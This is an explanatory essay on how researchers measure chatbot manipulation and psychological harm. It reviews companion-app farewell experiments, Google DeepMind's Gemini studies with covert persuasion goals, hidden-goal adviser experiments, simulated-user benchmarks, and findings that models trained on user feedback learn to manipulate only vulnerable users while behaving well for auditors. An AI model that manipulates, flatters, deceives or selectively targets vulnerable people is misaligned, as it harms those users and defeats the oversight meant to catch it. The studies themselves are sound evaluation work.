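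To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, and then told them to send a farewell. Jessie gave one of six replies at random, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. (The neutral reply in that experiment was slightly different.)

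| Jessie's reply | Average time after the reply | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
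| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times refers to the number of messages. The most effective reply kept users chatting for about 82 seconds longer. Some of this effect may not be manipulation, because people usually ask "What is it?" when someone says they have one more thing to say, whereas a neutral goodbye leaves nothing to answer. An innocent question, such as whether the user had enjoyed the chat, would have been a more informative comparison. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had somewhere else to be.

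Statistical analysis linked the extra messages people sent after manipulative replies to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. De Freitas and colleagues had expected little guilt because participants had known the companion only briefly, and people who have talked to the same companion for months might react differently. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One participant responded to the pleading by reassuring the companion, Jessie, that she had been "more than enough".

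The study measured anger and guilt only right after the chat, so it cannot show whether such farewells cause lasting distress. In an online discussion of the experiment, one person wrote that Jessie's reply reminded them of a former partner who had threatened suicide over a break-up. An average rating would not show how such a message affects the few people with that kind of history.

The teaser about "one more thing" kept people longest. Participants who read it were no more inclined to stop using the app or complain about it than those who read a neutral goodbye, although they rated the message as more manipulative. A company that judged its goodbye messages only by time spent, complaints and cancellations would have no reason to remove the teaser.

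## How is manipulation by chatbots measured?

Manipulation by chatbots can be measured by propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative tactics, and by efficacy, which is how far it changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control condition. De Freitas and colleagues measured both when they studied companion apps. They assessed propensity by counting how often the apps answered a goodbye manipulatively. In a separate experiment, they assessed efficacy by timing how much longer such answers kept people chatting.

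Measuring how often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) can't replace measuring how much it changes people's beliefs or decisions (its efficacy), or vice versa. A shopping chatbot that warns every customer "you'll regret it if you wait" has a high propensity, but no efficacy if customers ignore it. Another chatbot might follow the shop's instructions to recommend the most expensive of three laptops in a calm, factual tone, and could change many decisions without using any tactic that a researcher would think to count. High efficacy also doesn't prove manipulation, since a chatbot may change many smokers' minds by giving them good evidence for stopping.

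### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both quantities for Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by their own company. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries: the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

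- **Cards.** People turned over cards with written arguments that favoured one side. They did not talk to an AI.
- **Covert goal.** People exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had secret instructions to win them over to one side. The instructions also told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- **Told to manipulate.** Gemini had the same kind of secret goal, along with instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

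Afterwards, people gave their opinion again and could act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus (\$3 in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary \$1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a \$1 bonus on their plan. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements and could trade bonus money for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

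To measure propensity, another language model checked each of Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. It flagged at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only a covert goal. Appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, and appeals to guilt were the most common.

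These are rates per reply, so the rates per conversation must be higher. If each reply independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a tactic, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The true figure depends on how much the tactics cluster in particular conversations.

### What changed people's minds

Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as odds ratios. In the finance studies, 327 of the people who talked to the chatbot with instructions to manipulate switched to the fund it favoured, and 175 who could have switched did not. Among people who read the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not. The odds ratio is

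(327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) = 3.44

The share who switched was 65% with the chatbot and 35% with the cards, so switching was a little under twice as likely with the chatbot, not 3.44 times as likely. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference from the cards, and a ratio below 1 means that the cards worked better.

In the table, "strengthened" means people moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale they already favoured, and "switched sides" means they crossed the midpoint. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

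| Outcome | Gemini's instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | Manipulate | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Covert goal only | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Switched sides | Manipulate | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Covert goal only | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | Manipulate | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Covert goal only | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
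| Gave up or staked money | Manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| | Covert goal only | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

The effects on money were smaller than those on opinion and were significant only in finance, where 62% of people staked their bonus after talking to the manipulative chatbot, compared with 52% after reading the cards. Manipulation may not explain that difference, since talking through two unfamiliar funds could also have helped people understand their plan better and so feel more confident about it.

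In health, a chatbot with only a covert goal strengthened people's views less often than the cards did (50% versus 58%). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training made it stick closely to its script on medical subjects, and participants did find it more repetitive and less helpful there than in the other domains. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users.

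The cards explain much of the difference between domains. The manipulative chatbot strengthened the views of a larger share of eligible people in health (59%) than in finance (49%). Its odds ratio was far higher in finance because the finance cards strengthened only 17% of people's views. The chatbot did better in finance at getting people to switch sides. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the AI was least effective on health topics, but this is true only relative to the cards.

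### More tactics, but not more influence

Only the policy studies measured both propensity and efficacy. The rate of tactics more than tripled when chatbots were instructed to manipulate, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly from those with a covert goal alone. In finance and health, the instructions did affect three of the eight outcomes, all three of them changes of opinion. Nobody counted the tactics in those conversations, so it is unclear whether the tactics caused the differences.

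In policy conversations, people were less likely to change their opinions in Gemini's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No tactic was significantly linked to what people signed or donated.

The researchers did not assign tactics to conversations at random, so they cannot tell whether fear and guilt backfire. Gemini may have used fear when someone was already resisting. To separate cause from effect, the researchers would have to randomly assign the tactic the model uses with each person.

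Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American samples differed from each other in fewer than half. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their views less often but were more willing to act and to give up money. These comparisons pool all three conditions, including the cards, so they show that the samples behaved differently but not that Gemini had more influence in one country than another. Perhaps Indian participants were readier to donate whatever they had read. The materials also differed, since Indian participants considered local policies and Indian funds.

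### What the control group leaves out

The comparison with cards mixes the effect of manipulation with the effect of having a conversation, since a chatbot might well do better than cards simply because it answers questions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o changed political opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the size of the effect of conversation is unsettled.

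Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, including those that came from a good argument. To isolate manipulation, they would need another control group, in which a chatbot argued openly for the same side using only accurate evidence. If the manipulative chatbot changed no more minds than the one in this group, the odds ratios would mainly show how persuasive Gemini is.

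Propensity also has a weakness, because a language model judge did the counting. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples. On harder cases, drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Experts agreed with the judge slightly more than with the lay raters, but agreement was poor in both cases (0.15 and −0.05, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The 30.3% rate is therefore less precise than it looks. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is more reliable, provided that the judge made similar mistakes in both conditions.

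### Advisers with a hidden goal

In an experiment reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good solution and three harmful ones. The control group consulted a neutral chatbot that aimed to benefit them. A second group consulted a chatbot with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third group's chatbot had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

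In the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative adviser and in 13% with the neutral one. In the financial problems, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative adviser. For the neutral adviser in the financial problems, the paper gives 28% in its results and 36% in its abstract.

As in the policy studies, adding tactics to a hidden goal made little difference to what people chose, but it may have made the adviser's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial group, 29% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted when the adviser had tactics, compared with 13% when it had only the hidden goal. Most people in both cases still called the adviser helpful.

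A neutral adviser is a better comparison than a card, but this one also influenced people's choices. It moved them to the best financial option in 32% of cases, compared with about 5% for the manipulative advisers. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. A third group that received no advice would have separated the two effects.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations closer to ordinary use. Its 1,035 participants each chose an everyday question to ask GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the person dependent on it, and in others it had a hidden aim meant to help. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those who asked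 about loneliness, for instance, rated a statement about whether AI can provide emotional support.

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the instructions from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation to all the conversations, producing nine scores for each. Eight of the nine scores had no significant relationship with how far a person's belief moved. The ninth, a simple rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. When the researchers asked language models to predict the change directly, the best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual change, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people.

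The detectors are still useful, because a guilt trip is manipulative even if it fails. But a company can't scan its chat logs for manipulative language to find out which users changed their minds. A change of mind also isn't always a bad sign. Someone who has just had a comforting conversation with a chatbot has some evidence that AI can provide emotional support, whatever the chatbot's hidden aim.

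### Does exposing the tactics help?

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, adapted this set-up to test a defence. Their interface labels manipulative replies during the conversation. A user can open a label to see the suspicious words highlighted, the name of the tactic, and the hidden aim it may serve. In early interviews with 12 people, hardly anyone used a side panel that listed every tactic so far, so the researchers replaced it with a short summary.

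In the main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw the labels moved 78% less towards that aim than those who did not, and they rated the advice as more biased.

Other kinds of disclosure have done much less. Defaults still work when people know about them, and a warning about microtargeted adverts did not remove the adverts' advantage. Smith and colleagues' disclosure probably did more because it showed people what was wrong with particular sentences and whose interests those sentences might serve. An employer who discloses a pension default gives workers no comparable reason to reject it. Some participants may also have reported less change because the labels made it obvious what the researchers were studying.

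Every chatbot in the experiment had a harmful aim, so distrust was always the right response. In ordinary use, the software would sometimes flag an honest chatbot as manipulative, and people might then reject good advice. Repeating the experiment with honest chatbots and some false alarms would show how much harm the false alarms do.

### Tests with simulated users

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot ethically try to cause serious harm, so many benchmarks use no human participants. DarkBench scores a model's replies to fixed prompts. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models hold four-round conversations with a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, from emotional support to consumer advice. In each scenario, the model had an objective hidden from the user. A judge then scored the model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, for a maximum of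 150.

Four models had average scores above 30: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They are among the more capable models in the test, so manipulation may be linked to ability. Training probably matters too, because GPT-5.4 is just as capable in general but scored lower. The judge found flattering feedback and concealed aims, but it never found a model flatly denying facts.

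Unlike the human studies, CogManip found a very close link between tactics and influence. The higher a model's manipulation score, the less the simulated users resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. This may not apply to people, because GPT-4o played all the users and also served as the judge, so the result may partly reflect how GPT-4o models the behavior of manipulated people. Yue and colleagues also calculated the correlation from 65 averages, each covering 200 conversations, which removes the differences between individuals that make real belief change hard to predict.

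Simulated users may also change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with a language model, the share of Gemini's replies containing a manipulative tactic rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was given a covert goal. They think this was probably because simulated participants converse differently from real ones. In a condition that the human studies lacked, Gemini's only task was to help the simulated user reach a decision, and the share was 1.9%. A covert goal therefore seems to lead Gemini to use manipulative tactics that are otherwise rare, though the exact rates should not be applied to human conversations.

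### Persuasion by facts, some of them false

The large political trials of 2025 suggest that a chatbot may not need the tactics on these lists to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Telling the model to reframe the issue in moral terms, or to use a sympathetic interviewing method called deep canvassing, worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change on the 100-point scale.

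About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the setups that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced an average shift of 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

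The persuasion does not seem to have come from the falsehoods. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the trials, suggested in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the falsehoods appear because a chatbot that needs a huge number of facts will "run out of good ones".

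*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before real elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, mostly among people who had opposed the candidate, and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

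In the Canadian experiment, some chatbots were told to avoid facts and evidence. Those supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7.2 points when they could use facts. Avoiding facts made no significant difference to voting intentions for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. Facts help chatbots persuade in some cases, but the evidence is less uniform than the headlines suggested.

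In Canada, Lin and colleagues' chatbots were about 5 points less accurate, on a 100-point scale, when instructed to avoid facts. This also complicates the idea that accuracy falls as the number of facts rises. In all three countries, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported the candidate on the right. The gap was over 20 points in the United States and much smaller in Canada and Poland.

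These ratings came from an AI fact-checker, which could be politically biased. Lin and colleagues asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans to assess a sample of 80 verdicts, and the group's average assessment agreed with every one. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the gap reflects imbalances in what the models "know".

Whether this is manipulation depends on the account of manipulation used. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so the influence was not hidden. Rational persuasion normally relies on accurate, relevant evidence. But GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use information. Conversations in those trials lasted nine minutes on average, which would mean a claim about every 20 seconds. Nobody can weigh evidence at that speed. This resembles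 Cohen's example of a doctor who misleads a patient by giving too much detail.

The usual measures would miss this problem. Google DeepMind's studies count eight tactics, but simply stating a false fact is not one of them, so a chatbot could win votes with invented statistics and still have a propensity of zero. A fuller test would check whether the claims were accurate and whether people kept their new opinion after seeing corrections.

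### Manipulation learned from approval

In most of these experiments, researchers gave the chatbot the goal of changing people's minds. Training can also produce manipulation that nobody intended, because a model rewarded for users' approval may learn to get it through flattery or false reassurance.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

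A small invented calculation shows why targeting pays. Suppose that honest replies earn approval from 70% of all users. Manipulative replies earn it from 95% of vulnerable users but only 30% of the rest. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average approval rates are:

- honest with everyone: 70%
- manipulative with everyone: 0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 30% = 31.3%
- manipulative only with the vulnerable: 0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 70% = 70.5%

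Training would quickly discourage a model from manipulating every user. But a model that can tell users apart gains half a percentage point by manipulating the few who respond well to it, and training rewards even that small gain.

Later evidence from real people supports parts of this account. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that flattered users after adding a reward based on their ratings, although it did not flatter only susceptible users. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each step. With open-source chatbots, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had instructed the chatbots to be less accurate. The researchers rewarded changes of opinion rather than approval, and did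 not report whether the method singled out vulnerable people.

A chatbot's average propensity to manipulate is misleading if it targets particular users. Suppose a chatbot manipulates the vulnerable 2% of its users in every conversation and nobody else. An auditor who reads 100 conversations chosen at random has a 13% chance of seeing no manipulation, and otherwise will probably see only one or two cases. The auditor could easily dismiss those cases as accidents without knowing that all the users involved were vulnerable.

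## What evidence would show that an algorithm caused psychological harm?

To show that an algorithm harmed someone psychologically, researchers have to measure the person's mental health and have grounds for thinking it would have been better without the algorithm's influence. Most experiments on chatbots and dark patterns instead measure changed opinions, accepted offers or extra minutes of use. A person can show all three and still be in good mental health.

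### What counts as psychological harm

El-Sayed and colleagues define psychological harm as "negative impacts on mental and emotional well-being". They give the example of a mental health chatbot that keeps agreeing with people that nobody truly understands them, and so inadvertently persuades them not to seek professional help. Research needs a narrower definition, because this one would count the sadness people feel during a sad film as harm. A workable definition covers five kinds of effect, but only when they are severe or lasting.

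| Effect | What researchers could measure | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Fear, shame or misery that persists for weeks | Irritation at a pop-up |
| Symptoms | Scores on a standard questionnaire for depression or anxiety, or a clinician's diagnosis | One bad day |
| Impaired functioning | Lost sleep, missed work or school, withdrawal from friends | Less time for a hobby |
| Dependence | Failed attempts to cut down, and continued use despite the costs | Frequent use |
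| Loss of confidence in one's judgement | Inability to make decisions the person used to make alone | Asking for advice |

El-Sayed and colleagues would class dependence on an AI system as autonomy harm when users rely on it for important life choices until they lose the ability, or the inclination, to think such choices through. Those users might be content, and a depression questionnaire would then miss the problem, so a study has to measure dependence separately.

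Psychological harm is a different outcome from regret, lost money or a changed opinion. A woman who pays for a year of an unwanted subscription has lost money and probably regrets it, but she has suffered psychological harm only if the episode leaves her, for example, sleepless with worry. If a chatbot persuades someone to vote for another party, that person may have a serious complaint about how it did so, but the change of opinion is not itself psychological harm.

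### Four links from influence to harm

In an invented example, a companion app pleads with users whenever they say goodbye. A student who chats with it late at night becomes depressed over the winter, and his parents blame the pleading. Their claim has four links:

1. The app exerted the influence: it did plead with him, and often.
2. The influence was manipulative.
3. It changed him: he stayed up later than he otherwise would have, or came to feel responsible for the app.
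4. The change harmed him: he became more depressed than he would have been without it.

A chat log can show whether an app sent pleading messages. A feed is harder to check because ranking software also influences people by leaving posts out, and a screenshot doesn't show which posts a different ranking would have put at the top.

An experiment alone cannot establish that the app's pleading was manipulative, because that depends partly on what manipulation is. The wording may not show it either. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or part of a harmless conversation, and he doubts that anyone can reliably tell which without knowing the motive behind a message or how it came about. The best evidence might be an internal record showing that the company kept the pleading because users stayed longer.

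The last two links require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Researchers also need to find the change and the harm in the same people, because either can occur without the other. The pleading might keep the student up for two minutes and do him no harm. Or the app might plead mostly with cheerful users who ignore it, while other users become depressed for unrelated reasons.

In studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the rate of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict even changes of opinion, which are much easier to produce than depression. El-Sayed and colleagues expect manipulation to lead to bad outcomes often, because it leaves people less able to make well-informed choices. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that if manipulation turned out to be strongly associated with harm, developers could test a model's behaviour before release and infer its likely effects.

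### Why comparing users with non-users is not enough

In a deactivation trial, researchers choose people at random to stop using a service for a few weeks, often for payment, and compare them with people who carry on. Random choice makes the groups alike on average at the start. If those who stop end up less depressed than those who carry on, the service was probably making people like them worse off.

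A trial in which people felt better after leaving a social media site would not show whether anything in the service was manipulative or whether manipulation changed anyone. People who leave also lose their friends' holiday photographs, the news, the adverts and a reason to stay up late, and any of these changes could explain the improvement. A trial that finds no effect is just as hard to interpret, because the benefits of the rest of the service can hide the harm from one feature.

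A better design has three groups. One does not use the system, another uses it with the suspect feature removed, and a third uses it as the company provides it. Suppose a trial of the companion app produced these invented results:

| Group | Average distress after three months (0–100) |
|---|---|
| No app | 40 |
| App with neutral goodbyes | 34 |
| App as deployed, with pleading | 38 |

A trial without the middle group would correctly find that the app lowers distress by 2 points, but it would not show that the pleading raises distress by 4 points, cancelling two-thirds of the 6-point reduction the app could achieve without it. The parents could accurately cite the full trial as evidence that the pleading does harm, and the company could accurately cite it as evidence that the app helps overall.

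The middle group also helps control for expectations. People who give up an app know they have done so, and may report feeling better because they expect to. Users of the two versions need not know which one they have, so their expectations should be about the same.

Researchers need to choose the replacement carefully. If neutral goodbyes also end conversations sooner, the 4 points include the effect of spending less time on the app. If the pleading caused the extra time, that effect is part of the pleading's total effect, but finding out whether guilt or lost sleep caused the harm would require more groups, such as one whose app closes at midnight. With a feed, there may be no single feature to remove. Replacing a ranking based on predicted clicks with a chronological one changes nearly everything a person sees, including how interesting it is.

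### What other kinds of study can establish

Outside researchers can rarely alter a company's product, so they often have to use changes that happen anyway. In a staggered rollout, a feature reaches some places before others. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, describes a possible case. Meta has agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, and the British government expects similar protections for teenagers in the UK. If the American limits come first, researchers could compare the two countries. Suppose average distress fell from 40 to 37 among American teenagers and from 40 to 39 among British ones over the same months. The estimated effect would be

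(37 − 40) − (39 − 40) = −2 points

This comparison assumes that distress would otherwise have changed equally in both countries. Different exam dates or publicity about the court case could make that assumption false. The estimate would also reflect the combined effect of all the measures, and late-night use can be harmful without any manipulation.

Longitudinal surveys, which collect answers from the same people repeatedly, sometimes for years, can show whether heavy use came before or after the symptoms. A single survey can't show the order, so it can't rule out reverse causation, in which depression leads people to use an app more. Even if heavy use came first, that is weak evidence that it caused the symptoms, because something else could have caused both. For example, a break-up in January could increase someone's use in February and cause depression in March.

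Self-selection can produce a strong association between heavy use of an app and loneliness even if the app has no effect. Suppose an app makes nobody lonelier, and 200 of its 1,000 users are lonely to begin with. Half of the lonely users become heavy users, but only 10% of the others do. The heavy users are then 100 lonely people and 80 others, so 56% of them are lonely. Among the 820 light users, 100 are lonely, which is 12%. Heavy users are therefore over four times as likely to be lonely. Selection can also hide harm. If the people an app upsets most stop using it, a survey of current users will make it look safer than it is.

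Chat logs are the best evidence of what a chatbot wrote, and they also show how users replied. A log in which someone writes "I can't sleep, I keep thinking you're sad" gives some evidence that the chatbot affected them. But people bring their troubles to chatbots, so distress in a log may have begun long before the conversation. Logs also usually contain nothing about what happens after the user leaves, such as how they do at school the next day.

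Case reports describe one person in detail. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him to end his life. Such a case can reveal a danger nobody had thought to test for, and a full chat log may show exactly what the chatbot wrote. It is much harder to establish whether the man would have lived if he had not used the chatbot. A report is more persuasive if someone's symptoms ease when they stop using the system and return when they start again, although moods also rise and fall for other reasons.

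The number of case reports is weak evidence of how common a harm is. If a certain kind of crisis affects 1 in 10,000 people a year, a chatbot with 10 million users will have about 1,000 users in crisis each year even if it is harmless. Journalists could find hundreds of genuine cases, many with disturbing chat logs. If the chatbot doubled the risk, it would cause another 1,000 crises a year, but the individual reports might look much the same.

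### How many people does a study need?

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means that the study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and a 5% chance of reporting an effect if there is none. For a comparison of two averages, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. If scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, have a standard deviation of 5 points, an effect of 0.2 is one point.

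For events that either happen or don't, with probability *p*₁ in one group and *p*₂ in the other, the formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

| Effect to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | about 400 |
| 0.05 standard deviations | about 6,300 |
| A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |

A trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Many participants may never see the feature being studied, which shrinks the average effect. If pleading raises distress by 0.2 standard deviations in people who see it, but only a quarter of participants do, the average effect is 0.05 and the trial needs 6,300 people per group instead of 400. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment on farewells had roughly 190 people for each reply. Groups of that size can reliably detect a difference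 of about 0.28 standard deviations, which is enough to detect a large jump in messages sent but probably not a change in depression.

Studying rare events requires so many people because even with 235,000 per group, researchers would expect only about 24 crises in one group and 47 in the other. The three groups together would need around 700,000 people.

A case-control study, which is much cheaper than a randomised trial, compares the past app use of people who have had a psychological crisis with that of similar people who have not. If 20% of the comparison group are heavy users and heavy use doubles the risk, about 33% of the people who had a crisis will be heavy users, and some 170 people in each group are enough to detect the difference. But researchers don't assign heavy use at random, so the same result could appear because people who are already unwell turn to the app.

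### How a small average can hide serious harm

Suppose a feature lowers the well-being of 2% of users by one standard deviation, a serious decline, and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is a decline of 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need about 39,000 people per group to detect it, and a reader of the results might well dismiss it as trivial. If the feature also made 40% of users slightly happier, by 0.05 standard deviations, the average effect would be zero.

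An algorithm could plausibly harm only a small group of users, because models trained on simulated users have learned to manipulate only the vulnerable 2% of them. Researchers can look for such harm by comparing how many people get much worse with and without the feature. If 5% of users would have deteriorated badly anyway and the feature raises this to 7%, about 2,200 people per group are enough to detect the increase.

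Studying vulnerable people separately would be even more efficient. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health and loneliness among the factors that can make people easier to influence. If researchers could identify the affected 2% in advance, they would need fewer than 20 people per group. In practice they would have to guess who is vulnerable, and they should commit to that guess before seeing the results. A team that tests 20 unrelated subgroups at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one effect where none exists.

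### What researchers may not do

Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in experiments on people is not defensible, so they used changes in beliefs and behaviour as stand-ins for harmful outcomes. A review board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the studies. Afterwards participants had to watch a debriefing video and pass a quiz. These precautions are reasonable, but they mean that even a perfect result would not test whether changed beliefs lead to harm.

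Removing a suspect feature is easier to justify than adding one. Users of the companion app already receive pleading messages when they say goodbye, so a trial that gives half of them neutral messages exposes nobody to a new danger. A researcher who built a pleading chatbot and gave it to lonely teenagers for six months would be introducing the danger. Even in a removal trial, researchers would have to intervene if a participant became suicidal, which would reduce the harm they were trying to measure.

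Harms that develop slowly are also hard to study. If 10% of participants drop out each month, only 53% remain after six months, so a trial that needs 400 people per group at the end must start with about 750 in each. Recruiting more people does not correct the bias that results if those who were harmed are more likely to drop out. The company may also update its model during the trial, so that the system in use at the end differs from the one participants started with.

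### Who holds the data?

Platforms know what they showed each user and which version of a feature each user had. Outsiders have been losing access even to public posts. Boutopoulou notes that X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool in 2024.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess "systemic risks", including serious harm to people's mental well-being, and to give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes to this data under Article 40. Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data. For data that the platform keeps private, a national regulator must first approve both the researcher and the request. Applicants have to show,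 among other things, that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and need all the data they ask for.

Getting access to private data has been slow. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026. In *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), Goanta and Iamnitchi report that they failed five of the seven criteria. They could not prove that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

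The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026. Regulators had not approved any by mid-September, according to the media scholar Axel Bruns's notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller (Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). X rejects about three-quarters of the requests researchers make directly to it, while TikTok approves about three-quarters, according to another conference report on Bruns's site, snurb.info.

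The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which brings it under the Act's special rules, and that it has until the end of December 2026 to comply. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a companion app with a few million lonely users would be exempt from these rules, even if it sent them pleading messages.

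Even with access to a platform's files, researchers would still lack a measure of mental health. Data donation could help, because volunteers who hand over their own records can also fill in a questionnaire. It is one of three routes that a British expert taskforce recommends in its final report, along with clearer rules for collecting public posts and an independent body to manage access to platform data (Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). But volunteers select themselves, and people ashamed of how much they talk to a companion app may be especially unlikely to donate their chats.

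Companies' own A/B tests could be more useful than any of these records. A large platform can randomly assign hundreds of thousands of people in a single test, which is the number needed according to the calculation for rare events. Researchers have asked for access to such tests under the Act, according to Bruns's notes. The results would show how a feature affected clicks and time spent, but they could show its effect on mental health only if the company had also asked people how they were doing.

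## What harm have studies of feeds and chatbots found?

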